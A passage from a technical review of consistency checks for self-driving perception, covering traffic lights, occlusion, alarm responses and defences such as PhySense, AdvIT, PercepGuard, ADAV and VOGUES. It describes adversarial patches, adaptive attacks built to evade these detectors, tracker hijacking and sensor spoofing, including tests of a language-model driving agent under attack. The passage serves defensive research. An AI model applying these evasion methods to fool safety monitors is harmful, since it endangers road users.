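*Method for Recognizing Traffic Light, Device, and Vehicle* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021), a Baidu patent, gives time limits that Apollo's documentation lacks, although it isn't presented as a description of Apollo's code. A light that repeatedly goes dark for 450 to 550 milliseconds is blinking normally. If the dark periods are shorter, the patent suggests a cause such as the camera, and the vehicle acts as if the colour were steady. If the light stays dark for longer, it has failed, and the vehicle pulls over. The table applies these limits to five cases, including the two pulsed lamps above.

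| Real cause | Dark for | Result under the patent's limits | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| pulsed lamp, camera at 30 frames a second | up to about 0.07 s | camera effect | yes |
| signal flashing once a second, lit half the time | 0.5 s | normal blink | yes |
| signal flashing once a second, lit two thirds of the time | 0.33 s | camera effect | no |
| pulsed lamp, camera at 20 frames a second | 4 s | failure | no |
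| broken lamp | permanently | failure | yes |

The frame rate also limits how precisely the software can measure these times. Li and colleagues give six frames a second as an example of a minimum, which puts frames 167 milliseconds apart. Three dark frames in a row could then come from any dark period between 333 and 667 milliseconds, so the software can't apply limits only 100 milliseconds apart. The timer has to use uncorrected readings, because the patent's method replaces a dark reading with the previous colour.

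Wu and colleagues instead detect flashing by comparing the shares of lit and dark readings with limits of one half and two thirds, which they take from US rules for signals. The length of the cycle also matters, because a test of the lit share alone would accept the pulsed lamp above, which looks lit in 60% of frames. The method also needs time to observe the flashing, and because of this delay the system reported a flashing arrow as "off" 195 times on a test set with 2,226 labels for that arrow.

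Checking other lights at the junction can settle the matter sooner. When several lights control the same movement, Li and colleagues rank any lit colour above a dark reading. Polley and colleagues use the colour of the light they read with the most confidence. Neither method helps where there is only one light.

### Hidden objects

A rule for vanishing objects should make an exception only if something could be hiding the object. The check can decide this in four steps:

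1. Predict where the object should appear in the new frame.
2. Determine whether that place is outside the image or behind a nearer object.
3. If it is, stop counting missed frames but keep the track.
4. When the place is visible again, expect a detection there and compare its label with the earlier ones.

New objects need a similar exception, since a car may emerge from behind a truck. An engineer can extend *PerceMon*'s exception for the edges of the image to the outlines of nearer objects. But on a crowded street, much of the image lies near an outline, and a false object could appear in any of those places without raising an alarm. If the detector reports a truck that isn't there, the check also raises no alarm when the detector misses real objects in the area the truck would hide.

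The system also has to recognize whatever is blocking its view. In a road test by Polley and colleagues, a tree branch and a post partly covered traffic lights and caused brief wrong readings. A check that looks only for vehicles and people in front of the light would have made no exception for the branch or the post.

While a traffic light is hidden, the program can still use the transition table to estimate how quickly the last colour becomes unreliable, by applying the prediction step and skipping the reading. With the probabilities above, a light last seen red has a 96% chance of still being red after 15 frames and a 79% chance after ten seconds. Wu and colleagues stop reporting a light after 15 frames without a detection. In Polley and colleagues' system, an old reading loses all its weight after three seconds. Either limit reduces the danger of acting on an old label.

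*Video-based Traffic Light Recognition by Rockchip RV1126 for Autonomous Driving* (2025) instead uses a neural network that processes several successive frames at once to cope with hidden lights. This needs fewer hand-written rules, but it is harder to check because it is a form of temporal fusion.

### Moving cameras and cuts

When a vehicle turns, everything in the image shifts. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a turn of two degrees between frames moves a distant light about 35 pixels sideways. Most of the traffic lights that Polley and colleagues labeled were about four pixels wide, so a light's bounding boxes in the two frames wouldn't overlap. A check that compares positions in the image would report that one light had vanished and another had appeared.

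To correct for this, Wu and colleagues start with the time at which the camera took the image and estimate the vehicle's position and heading at that moment. They then convert the light's position on the map into coordinates relative to the camera. If the light is x metres to the side, y metres down and z metres ahead, it should appear at pixel

u = f x/z + cₓ, v = f y/z + c_y

where f is the focal length in pixels and (cₓ, c_y) is the centre of the image. The check compares the new detection with this predicted position instead of the old box.

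If the vehicle's estimated position is wrong by half a metre, a light 50 metres away appears 10 pixels from its predicted position. That could be enough for the program to link it to the wrong light. Polley and colleagues reduce this risk by pairing all detections with all mapped lights at once, choosing the pairs with the smallest total distance. This can still give the correct pairs when an error shifts every predicted position to the right, whereas matching each detection to the nearest light may not. They accept a pair only if the detection's line of sight passes within two metres of the mapped light.

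No correction for movement can link objects across a cut in edited video. For television news, Kang and colleagues used scene cuts that the research lab supplying the footage had already computed, and compared only faces that overlapped closely within a scene. If the software misses a cut, the check treats two people who sit in the same part of the picture as one person whose hair changes. The lab ran face detection every three seconds, so a scene shorter than that contains at most one processed frame, which leaves nothing to compare. Frames lost by a vehicle's camera have a similar effect, but the gap in the timestamps makes them easy to find.

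### Errors on a real drive

Polley and colleagues tested their system for 230 minutes in the German city of Karlsruhe, with the software driving, and the safety driver never had to override its traffic-light decisions. They labelled the first ten minutes frame by frame by hand. Within 120 metres of a light, the output never changed colour wrongly and was correct 99.33% of the time. The remaining errors were delays after real changes. Beyond 120 metres, the output changed wrongly twice, because of the branch and the post, both times at turns with only one light.

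Ten minutes is too short to establish a low error rate. Two errors in that time correspond to 12 an hour, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 43. Even the stretch without errors is consistent with a true rate of up to about 18 an hour. These are also errors in the smoothed output, not false alarms from a check. The measured delay does give some guidance for setting a check, because one that compared each new reading with the accepted colour would find a conflict for several readings after every real change. It would have to wait at least as long as the delay before raising an alarm.

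### What the exceptions let through

Exceptions for real changes are defined by the form and speed of the change, so an error with the same form and speed also passes. If the detector misreads red as green for as long as a normal green phase, the readings satisfy both the order rule and the duration rule. A check that allows half a second of darkness for a flashing signal will also miss the error when the detector loses a steady light for half a second. Tighter limits catch more of these errors but also raise more false alarms about real changes.

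Rare events cause the opposite problem, because a program may dismiss a real change as an error. Suppose a signal jumps from green to flashing red for a train at one junction in 10,000, while the detector produces the same sequence by mistake at one in 1,000. Only one in 11 of these sequences is real. A program that always treats the sequence as an error will be right ten times out of 11, but the other time it will ignore a real warning that a train is coming.

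## Deciding what the system does after an alarm

An alarm does not show which frame is wrong, and the car keeps moving while that is unresolved. Possible responses range from saving the frames to stopping the car. Any response that replaces the label depends on a guess about which frame is right.

### From saving frames to stopping the car

The mildest response is to log the frames around the alarm so that people can label them later or engineers can use them to retrain the detector. Logging doesn't require knowing which frame is wrong, but the car that raised the alarm still acts on the wrong label. Logging remains practical when false alarms are frequent. The 72 false alarms an hour in the busy scene described earlier would add some useless clips to an archive, whereas braking for each one would make the car unusable.

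After an alarm, the system can hold the last label it accepted. This assumes that the older label is right and the newer one wrong, which is reasonable when a single blurred frame interrupts a long run of consistent labels. The assumption fails when the detector mislabels a distant cyclist as a car and corrects the label at closer range, because the system then discards the correction. A time limit on the hold reduces the harm from such errors.

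A majority vote works only if most frames in the window are right, so it fails when an error persists. It also does little to steady a label that alternates. If the last five labels are "car", "truck", "car", "truck", "car", the vote returns "car". One frame later, the window contains three "truck" labels and the vote returns "truck". With strict alternation, a vote over any odd number of frames returns the newest label, so the output flickers as much as the input. A vote over an even number of frames results in a tie.

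The system can also mark the label as uncertain but keep the object's position and velocity. It then doesn't have to guess which label is right, but it must assume that the detections belong to one real object and that the boxes are roughly in the right place. If the track has passed to a different object, the velocity will be wrong. A jump of two metres between frames 0.1 seconds apart looks like a speed of 20 m/s, so the system should check that the motion is smooth before it relies on the track. If the detector has reported an object that isn't there, the car may slow down unnecessarily.

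The strongest responses, neither of which depends on any label, are to slow the car regardless of where the object is or to hand control to a person. Slowing down is safe only if the traffic behind can react, and a needless hard stop can cause a rear-end collision. Handing over control requires someone who is ready to drive.

### An object 40 metres ahead

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and a pedestrian is standing in its lane 40 metres ahead. The perception system runs at 10 frames a second. Its label for the pedestrian alternates between "pedestrian" and "debris" for one second, then settles on "pedestrian". The planner, which chooses the car's path and speed, brakes at 3 m/s² for a pedestrian and drives over debris. To avoid jerking the brakes on and off, it does not react to a label that has just changed.

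A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a stops within a distance of

v² / (2a)

which here is 225/6, or 37.5 metres. The car can stop 2.5 metres short of the pedestrian, but only if it starts braking at once. The table shows the state of the car after the second of alternating labels.

| Response | Distance used | Speed afterwards | Braking then needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| log the frames only | 15 m | 15 m/s | 4.5 m/s² |
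| hold the last label, "debris" | 15 m | 15 m/s | 4.5 m/s² |
| hold the last label, "pedestrian" | 13.5 m | 12 m/s | 2.7 m/s² |
| three-of-five vote | 15 m | 15 m/s | 4.5 m/s² |
| mark as uncertain, brake at 3 m/s² | 13.5 m | 12 m/s | 2.7 m/s² |
| slow the whole car at 1.5 m/s² | 14.3 m | 13.5 m/s | 3.5 m/s² |
| hand over, driver not yet braking | 15 m | 15 m/s | 4.5 m/s² |

The distances differ by at most 1.5 metres, but the difference in speed matters. A car that has waited for the label to settle has 25 metres left and needs 37.5 metres to stop at the planner's usual braking rate. If it brakes no harder, it hits the pedestrian at 8.7 m/s, about 31 km/h. The table also leaves out the extra frames the planner needs to confirm that the label has settled, and the car travels another 1.5 metres during each one.

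Holding the label gives the best result or one of the worst, depending on which label came last. If the system holds "debris" for a further second, only 10 metres remain and the car would have to brake at more than 11 m/s², which is more than most cars can do on a dry road. Marking the label as uncertain works as well as holding the label does in the best case. Handing over to the driver leaves very little time, because even braking at 7 m/s² the car needs 16 metres to stop, so the driver has to react within 1.6 seconds.

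### Planning without a settled label

The planner in this example fails because it waits to find out which label is correct. With either label, there is an object in the lane 40 metres ahead, and that is enough reason to start slowing down.

The same applies to an object that moves. Suppose the pedestrian is 3.7 metres to one side of the car's path and walking toward it at 1.4 m/s. When the car arrives in 2.7 seconds, the pedestrian will be directly in front of it. A planner that keeps the earlier positions can calculate this without knowing what the object is. A planner that discards them whenever the label changes treats the pedestrian as a stationary object beside the road. Uber's planner discarded them in this way in Tempe, and braking was then suppressed for a further second.

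A label still helps predict what an object may do next, since a pedestrian can turn around in one step and a truck can't. While the label is uncertain, the planner can predict a path for each candidate label and choose a speed that is safe for all of them. This will sometimes slow the car more than necessary, but early, gentle braking does little harm, and the planner can cancel it when the label settles.

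False alarms also cause fairly little disruption with this response, because an uncertain label affects speed only if the object is in or near the car's path. If one of the 20 objects in the busy scene is there, and false alarms are spread evenly among the objects, about four of the 72 false alarms an hour could affect the car's speed. In many of those cases the car would be slowing for the object anyway.

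### What the UN regulation asks

The clearest legal statement on the subject is United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems (ALKS). These systems keep a car in its lane and control its speed in place of the driver. The United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to the regulation, which has been in force since January 2021.

According to the regulation's introduction, reproduced by the automotive information service MarkLines, an active system must "manage all situations including failures" without endangering the car's occupants or other road users. The regulation also sets requirements for handing over safely to the driver, and the system must be able to stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. As soon as the system asks the driver to take over, it must switch off any on-board display the driver is using for something else.

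On this wording, a manufacturer can't rely on the driver to deal with an alarm as soon as it sounds. The system has to keep driving safely until the driver takes over, even with doubtful labels. Higher speeds make this harder. At 130 km/h, a car travels 108 metres in the three seconds a driver might take to respond. GlobalAutoRegs' database entry *UN R157* (2021) records that amendments in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on the minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the system brings the car to a safe state by itself.

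The rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt lane keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are already approved under a separate UN regulation on automated driving systems.

### Traffic signs that the car remembers

Some cars on sale already hold labels for much longer than a second. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested the sign recognition in four recent car models from leading US brands. They parked each car on the roof of a parking garage and showed it a stop sign or a 25 mph sign for one or three seconds. Then they hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds and drove past where it had been.

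The researchers had no access to the software, so they inferred what it retained from the dashboard. A detected stop sign stays on the display until the car passes it, while a new speed limit appears only as the car passes the sign. In three of the four car models, the display behaved in every trial as if the sign were still there, even after 60 seconds. Object trackers typically keep a detection for less than three seconds. The fourth model, which reads stop signs but not speed limits, failed to retain the sign in every trial. The signs were temporary, so the cars could not have got them from a map. The tests covered only what the cars displayed, so they don't show whether any of them would have braked for a retained sign.

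Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization, because the system remembers the sign until the car reaches a certain place rather than for a set time. It suits traffic signs, since a stop sign still applies when a passing truck hides it. But it is a form of holding the last label, and it assumes that the car first read the sign correctly.

This affects attacks that hide a sign very differently from attacks that create a false one. To hide a sign, an attacker has to prevent every detection long enough for the car to store. To create a false sign, the attacker needs only one such detection. Suppose the car's approach contains m intervals, each long enough to store a sign, and an attack succeeds in each interval with probability x, independently of the others. Then

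P(sign stays hidden) = xᵐ

P(false sign is stored) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and the false-sign attack succeeds 97% of the time. There are five intervals when a sign is in view for five seconds and takes one second to store.

The calculation probably exaggerates the gap, because success in one interval is unlikely to be independent of success in the next. If a sticker works either throughout the approach or not at all, both probabilities are 50%. Wang and colleagues used a version of the formula that lets x vary with distance to reassess one published pair of attacks on academic detectors. The hiding attack fooled the detector in 87% of frames on average, but its estimated success rate against a car with sign memory was 45%. The estimate for the false sign was 88%.

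They also tested stickers meant to hide signs from the real cars, in 30 combinations of sticker design, sign and car. Twenty-eight never worked. The other two, each tested with the stop sign and a car that remembers signs, worked in all three attempts. A sticker can work despite memory if it prevents detection from every distance, because the car then has nothing to remember. Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason for the many failures, but it can't be the only one, because all six stickers they tried on the car without memory also failed.

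An accidental misreading would persist in the same way as a deliberate false sign. The tests don't show whether a car would remember a stop sign that flashed on a screen for half a second, because the shortest display tested was one second. A system could limit the damage by forgetting a sign if it has a clear view of the place and repeatedly finds nothing there. But a hiding sticker produces the same evidence, so this change would make hiding attacks easier again.

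It also isn't clear what these cars do when a sign's label changes, for example from 25 mph to 35 mph. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, but they worked out the consequences. If the car keeps its first reading, the result depends on the reading taken from farthest away, when the sign is smallest in the image. If later readings replace earlier ones, the displayed speed limit depends on the last reading before the car passes the sign.

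### Correcting a label with other evidence

A system can correct a label more reliably if it has evidence beyond the neighbouring labels. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, describe a system that estimates each object's position and dimensions in three dimensions from the camera images, then infers what the object is from four kinds of evidence:

- its size
- its surface texture, sampled at several small areas
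- its behaviour over time, such as turning or changing lanes
- its interactions with other objects, such as one vehicle following another

A patch on a car may make the detector label it "pedestrian", but the object is still as large as a car and moves like one, and the driver behind it still keeps a distance. PhySense uses cues like these to assign its own label. If that label differs from the detector's, PhySense raises an alarm and outputs its label as the correction.

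To combine the evidence, PhySense uses a conditional random field, a model that scores the labels for the whole scene together. In simplified notation, the score is

E = Σₖ [A(yₖ) + w₁(yₖ) B(yₖ)] + Σ₍ₖ,ⱼ₎ w₂(yₖ, yⱼ) I(k, j)

where yₖ is the proposed label for object k. A measures how well its size and texture fit that label, and B how well its behaviour does. I is 1 if objects k and j interact and 0 if they don't. The weights w₁ and w₂, which the system learns from data, reflect how informative the behaviour and interactions are for each kind of object. PhySense looks for the labels with the highest score. To save time, it carries a label over from earlier frames if that label has stayed the same and still agrees with the detector.

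Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on video with simulated patches and projected patterns, using the YOLOv3 detector and five kinds of object. The ranges in the table cover larger and smaller patches.

| Video | Attacks detected | Labels corrected | False alarms | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 99.7–100% | 98.2–98.3% | 4.8–5.1% | 0.041–0.044 s |
| KITTI | 100% | 99.99% | 0% | 0.026–0.028 s |
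| Carla (simulator) | 99.9% | 98.9% | 5.1–5.2% | 0.032–0.037 s |

The running time is short enough for driving, since a car at 15 m/s covers about 0.6 metres in 0.04 seconds. False alarms, where PhySense disagrees with a detector that was right, are more of a problem. At a 5% rate, PhySense would wrongly flag one object on average in a scene with 20 correctly labeled objects. Yu and colleagues found that most errors were confusions between cars and trucks, which rarely change how the self-driving car should drive. The paper also gives a miss rate of more than 5% for nuScenes, which is hard to reconcile with a detection rate of at least 99.7%.

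The test included only objects that the detector labeled correctly until the attack changed the label. The results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary flicker, where the object may be distant or partly hidden and PhySense's own evidence would be weaker too. Size was the most useful type of evidence. When the researchers removed it, the share of labels corrected fell to 70%, compared with 83% to 89% when they removed any other single type.

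PercepGuard, an earlier system that judges objects only by how their bounding boxes move and change, detected 95.9% of the same attacks but identified the right label in only 72.7%. This gap illustrates how much harder it is to correct a label than to notice that it is wrong. PercepGuard's false-alarm rate was 23.3%.

Yu and colleagues also recorded 8.6 hours of video from a Tesla Model 3 that encountered real patches, screens and projections. On these recordings, PhySense corrected slightly fewer labels than on the datasets because passing objects sometimes blocked the view. It did not control the Tesla. In a separate simulation, running PhySense alongside the driving software changed the car's path by less than three centimetres on average.

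### A language model that reads the last seven frames

A system can also leave the choice of response to a language model. Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks*, built an agent called HUDSON that turns the output of the driving software into a written description of the last seven frames, including each object's label, position and speed. The model has instructions to look for labels that change suddenly, objects that disappear, movements that don't fit an object's speed, and objects that don't belong, such as a stop sign on a highway. It then chooses an action, such as maintaining speed, slowing down or changing lanes.

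In 3,300 simulated attacks, each with four normal frames followed by three altered ones, GPT-4 detected the inconsistency in 83.3% of cases and chose a safe action in 86.4%. The 86.4% may be slightly too high. For attacks that shift an object's box, the paper's text reports 88% safe actions, but its breakdown averages 77.5%, which would lower the overall figure to about 83%. Without the special instructions, GPT-4 chose a safe action in only 14.5% of cases and never flagged a scene as inconsistent.

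Detecting an error did not always lead to the right response. When the attack added a false stop sign, GPT-4 detected something wrong in 90% of runs but responded safely in only 13%. In most runs it flagged the sign as doubtful and stopped anyway, which is understandable but is also what the attacker wanted.

In 100 normal scenes, GPT-4 raised seven false alarms. In five of them, it flagged a road as unrealistic because there were no other objects on it. The other two came from a simulator fault that changed a vehicle's identification number, the same kind of broken track that can set off a flicker rule. GPT-4 chose a safe action in all 100 scenes, though it slowed the car unnecessarily in ten.

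The agent was far too slow to control a car. GPT-4 took 11.8 seconds on average to reply, and the smaller models Llama-3-8B and Gemma-1.1-7B took 3.2 and 2.4 seconds. At 15 m/s, the car covers 177, 48 and 36 metres in those times. With the pedestrian 40 metres ahead, only Gemma would have replied before the car reached them, and by then the car would have been four metres away. These models date from 2024 and newer ones may be faster, but a reply would have to arrive within a few tenths of a second to be useful here.

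Song and colleagues also found that the agent made fewer safe decisions when it had fewer normal frames to refer to. In one test, a stop sign turned into a speed limit sign, and GPT-4 slowed the car on the grounds that trusting the earlier reading was safer. Holding the last label relies on the same assumption, which held in these tests because each one began with normal frames. A sticker on a real stop sign is already there when the sign comes into view, so the earliest readings may be wrong too.

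## Detecting attacks by comparing frames and motion

An attack on a perception system usually has to work for more than one frame, because a tracker waits for several matching detections before it confirms an object. The image changes between frames, so an attack that works on one often fails on the next, and a check can look for this disagreement between frames.

### Why an attack leaves a trace

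Many attacks change each pixel of an image by an amount too small for a person to notice. The attacker computes these changes, together called a perturbation, for one particular image. *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (Jia, Wei and Cao, 2019) attributes the effect of perturbations to the largely linear way neural networks process images, which lets small changes grow from layer to layer.

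A simplified example shows why a perturbation is fragile. Suppose a network's score is the sum of 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a random weight of +1 or −1. An attacker who raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers the others by ε raises the score by 10,000ε. If the pattern then shifts by a few pixels, each change is multiplied by a different pixel's weight. About half of the changes now lower the score, so they largely cancel, and the typical effect is only √10,000 × ε, or 100ε. Real networks are more complicated and tolerate some shifts, but a perturbation fitted to one frame still tends to lose much of its effect on the next.

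An adversarial patch is harder to detect by comparing frames because the attacker designs it to keep working as its position, size and background change. Mu (2024), in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection*, computed a patch by placing it on a different random image at each step, with a random position and size, and adjusting it to do as much damage as possible on average. A patch like this can fool the detector frame after frame without causing any flicker. Temporal checks may still detect it if objects suddenly vanish when it comes into view, or if an object with a false label moves in a way that doesn't fit the label.

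### Predicting the current frame with optical flow

Optical flow is an estimate of how far each pixel has moved between two frames. A program can use it to rearrange the pixels of an old frame into a prediction of the current one. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, use these predicted frames to detect attacks in four steps:

1. Estimate the flow between an earlier frame and the current frame.
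2. Add a little random noise to the flow and move the earlier frame's pixels accordingly.
3. Run the model on both the predicted frame and the current one.
4. Repeat this for several earlier frames, and raise an alarm if the outputs differ too much.

If the attacker has altered only the current frame, the frame predicted from earlier ones contains only clean pixels, so the model's output for it is correct. If the attacker has also altered the earlier frames, each with its own perturbation, moving their pixels to make the prediction disrupts those perturbations.

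The measure of agreement depends on the task. For object detection, Xiao and colleagues take each box in the predicted frame, find the box in the current frame that overlaps it most, and average the results:

c = (1/|P|) Σ max IoU(b, b′)

The sum runs over the set P of boxes b in the predicted frame, and the maximum is over the boxes b′ in the current frame. Suppose the predicted frame contains a car and a pedestrian, and an attack hides the pedestrian in the current frame. The car's best overlap might be 0.9 and the pedestrian's 0.1, which gives a score of 0.5.

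This formula ignores labels, so the score would stay high if an attack changed a label from "pedestrian" to "car" without moving the box. It would also stay high if an attack added a false object without changing the real ones, because the sum includes only boxes from the predicted frame.

Xiao and colleagues tested the method on object detection, human pose estimation, action recognition and the labeling of individual pixels. They report that it detected more than 95% of attacked frames. Their detailed results give the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked frame looks less consistent than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%. For object detection, the AUC was between 97% and 100%, even when the attacker had also altered the earlier frames. The AUC does not give the false-alarm rate, which depends on where the engineer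 sets the threshold.

In those tests, the perturbation was too small for people to see. Xiao and colleagues also varied its strength in a further test, with these results for object detection.

| Largest change to a pixel, out of 255 | AUC with one earlier frame | AUC with five earlier frames |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| 16 | 88.3% | 97.9% |
| 32 | 83.5% | 95.2% |

Stronger perturbations were harder to detect, probably because more of their effect remains when the pixels move. Using more previous frames made up for most of the drop in detection.

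Xiao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which searches for a perturbation E that fools the model on the current frame and on the predicted frames at once. In slightly simplified notation, it minimizes

L(g(X + E), Y) + (1/30) Σ L(g(X̂), Y)

where g is the model, X the current frame, Y the output the attacker wants and L the distance from that output. The sum runs over the predicted frames X̂, with 30 samples of the random noise for each. The detection rate stayed almost the same.

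This attack is severely limited because the predicted frames take their pixels from earlier frames, so E can influence them only by distorting the estimated flow. Someone who puts a patch in the scene doesn't have this limitation, because the patch also appears in the earlier frames.

Man, Muller and colleagues make this objection in *That Person Moves Like A Car*. They argue that AdvIT works only against perturbations of limited size, and that a patch designed to work on many images can keep the flow consistent. If such a patch is on the back of a truck, the optical flow moves it along with the truck, and the predicted frame contains a working patch in the right place. The model then makes the same mistake on both frames. They did not test AdvIT against a patch, but their argument follows directly from how the method works.

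The method is also fairly slow. Xiao and colleagues report a running time of 0.03 to 0.4 seconds, and at 10 frames a second, 0.4 seconds is a delay of four frames.

### Labels and detections in neighbouring frames

A simpler method is to compare the model's outputs for individual frames. Jia and colleagues did this with networks that recognize the action in a video clip. They removed the connections that carry information from one frame to the next, so that the network labeled each frame separately and temporal fusion did not hide the raw outputs.

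Their measure is the share of frames whose label differs from the labels on both sides:

α = (1/T) Σ [f(n − 1) ≠ f(n) and f(n + 1) ≠ f(n)]

T is the number of frames, and f(n) is the label of frame n. The bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. An α of at least 0.175 counts as an attack, and an α of at least 0.3 counts as an attack on every frame rather than a few. The table applies the 0.175 threshold to the car from the earlier examples.

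| Labels over ten frames | α | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| "car", but "bicycle" in frame 6 | 0.1 | no |
| "car", but "bicycle" in frames 3 and 7 | 0.2 | yes |
| "car", but "bicycle" in frames 6 and 7 | 0 | no |
| "bicycle" throughout | 0 | no |

Two identical wrong labels in a row escape detection, because each agrees with one of its neighbours. An attacker who knew the rule would only have to make every wrong label last for two frames. Jia and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker.

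The tests used UCF101, a collection of 13,320 clips showing 101 human actions. The paper describes a set of 500 clean clips and 1,000 attacked ones. Half of the attacked clips had a few altered frames, and the other half had every frame altered. At the chosen threshold, the check caught 88% of the attacks with a precision of 68%.

Those figures are hard to interpret because they don't fit the test set. Flagging every clip in it would give a precision of 67%, yet the paper reports 58% at its lowest threshold, where the check caught 95% of the attacks. If the clean and attacked clips were equal in number, a recall of 88% and a precision of 68% would imply false alarms on about 41% of clean clips, likely because of ordinary flicker.

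Mu's system, ADAV, looks for many detections vanishing at once. It uses YOLOv5s, a detector that scores 25,200 candidate boxes in every frame before discarding most of them. ADAV computes the mean squared difference between all of these raw outputs and those from half a second earlier. The difference averaged 25.5 (standard deviation 6.2) for two clean frames and 46.9 (standard deviation 4.7) when a patch had come into view between the frames.

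If the difference exceeds a threshold, ADAV traces it back to the pixels that contributed most, covers them with a neutral colour and runs the detector again. It stores the result as the reference for later frames.

Mu tested ADAV on 100 dashcam videos from the BDD100K driving dataset, using a clean version of each video and a version with a simulated patch that appeared after one to ten seconds. ADAV flagged 95% of the attacked frames when the patch was large and 52% when it was small. Mu considers the small patches less important because they do less damage.

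The paper gives no false-alarm rate, but its reported accuracy, precision and recall together imply that about 19% of clean frames trigger false alarms. The results for large and small patches both give this figure. So many false alarms would rule out braking at every alarm. ADAV's response is milder, and it leaves the image unchanged if it finds no suspicious pixels. ADAV lowered the detector's average precision on clean video only from 0.46 to 0.44, and raised it on attacked video from 0.22 to 0.36, which is still well below the clean figure.

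ADAV assumes that the first half-second is clean. If a patch is already in view when the system starts, objects are missing from both outputs, so there is little difference to detect. The alarm may instead sound when the patch leaves and the objects reappear. ADAV could also have trouble when the car approaches a patch slowly, because it often misses the patch at small sizes and then stores the affected output as a clean reference.

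Mu argues that a patch whose pattern changes over time must still pass the consistency check, but does not test a patch designed to pass it.

### Motion that does not suit the label

PercepGuard, a system by Man and colleagues, compares an object's label with how its bounding box moves. Seen from a car, a pedestrian usually has a tall, narrow box that starts near the centre of the image and drifts to one side. A car ahead has a wider box that tends to stay in the centre.

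PercepGuard learns these patterns with a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary. For each new frame, it does the following:

1. It takes the position of the box's centre, its height and its width.
2. It updates the summary with these four numbers.
3. It chooses the most likely kind of object from the summary, without using the image or the detector's label.
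4. Once the track is long enough, it raises an alarm if its choice differs from the detector's label.

This method can catch some errors that persist across frames. If the detector labels a car "person" in every frame, the box still has the shape and motion of a car.

Man and colleagues trained and tested PercepGuard on about 5,000 objects of five kinds from BDD100K. It raised false alarms on 5% of correctly labeled objects. It needed about five frames to decide, which they equate to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. However, the test videos ran at five frames a second, so five frames spanned 0.8 seconds. At 30 frames a second, a box moves much less over five frames, so PercepGuard might need more frames.

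PercepGuard was tested against simulated patches that make the YOLOv3 detector label a car "person". The adaptive attacker has full knowledge of PercepGuard and designs the patch to change the label and the bounding box together.

| Patch size in pixels | Detected, attacker unaware of PercepGuard | Detected, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| 40 × 40 | 100% | 90.3% |
| 60 × 60 | 100% | 85.6% |

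The whole image measures 416 by 416 pixels, so the largest patch would cover the back of most cars in the dataset. In another test, the attacker could alter everything in view except the sky, which might be possible with a very powerful projector. PercepGuard detected only 42% of these attacks.

The adaptive attack works because the box shows only relative motion. When two cars drive at the same speed, the one in front hardly moves in the image, like a pedestrian seen from a parked car. The attacker therefore only has to make the car's wide box tall and narrow.

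The car's own speed resolves this ambiguity. If the car is moving at 30 miles an hour and the object ahead stays the same distance away, the object isn't a pedestrian. When Man and colleagues gave PercepGuard the car's speed and its speed relative to the object, PercepGuard detected 99.4% of adaptive attacks with the largest patch. But this test used a driving simulator and only three kinds of object, so some of the improvement over 85.6% may come from the easier data. On clean video from the simulator, PercepGuard raised false alarms on 8% of objects.

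The speed readings also have to be genuine. Detection fell to 85% when the attacker could falsify both the camera image and the car's speed sensor, and to 73% when the attacker could also falsify the lidar. Falsifying the lidar but not the speed sensor lowered detection only to 98%, because changes in the size of the box already show whether an object is getting closer.

Man and colleagues then tried real attacks in a parking garage and on a campus street. They mounted a 40-inch monitor on the back of a pickup truck and followed it in a car with a dashboard camera. In other runs, they used a projector on the following car's dashboard. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks (96%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 99%). In the two it missed, the monitor showed pictures of people and both vehicles were moving at 2 miles an hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

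PercepGuard also detected all the adaptive attacks on the road. These used 20 × 20 patches, the largest a 40-inch monitor could show at five metres. Patches of that size had rarely evaded detection in simulation either. Man and colleagues estimate that a 60 × 60 patch would need a 120-inch display costing around $40,000.

In Yu and colleagues' later comparison with PhySense, PercepGuard's false-alarm rate was nearly five times the original 5%, possibly because the test data differed. Man and colleagues themselves advise against training PercepGuard on American roads and using it unchanged in Britain.

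PercepGuard also cannot check an object that the detector misses, because there is no box. And it relies on the tracker to report the box's movement correctly, which an attacker may prevent.

### Checking that a tracked object has parts

In a tracker hijacking attack, the attacker shifts the tracker's bounding box away from the real object. A pedestrian in the road may then appear to be on the pavement, or a car ahead may appear to change lanes. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) points out that PercepGuard would accept the false lane change, because real cars do change lanes.

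Their new system looks for the parts of each object, such as a person's head and limbs or a car's wheels and bumpers. It finds them with pose estimation, a technique that locates key points in an image, and draws a box around each group of parts. It then compares these boxes with the tracker's:

1. For each kind of object, VOGUES counts the tracked boxes and the groups of parts, and raises an alarm if the numbers differ.
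2. It links a tracked box to a group of parts if their intersection over union reaches a threshold, which for cars may be 0.5 or more.
3. It raises an alarm unless it can pair every tracked box with a different group of parts.
4. If the pairing succeeds, a recurrent network checks whether the parts have moved as expected since the previous frames.

Suppose a tracker is following two pedestrians, and an attacker shifts the second one's box to the side. The overlap ratio between box and parts might be 0.89 for the first pedestrian but only 0.03 for the second. VOGUES then cannot pair every box with a set of parts, so it raises an alarm in that frame. Unlike PercepGuard, it can also detect an attack that hides an object, because the object's parts are still visible but have no box.

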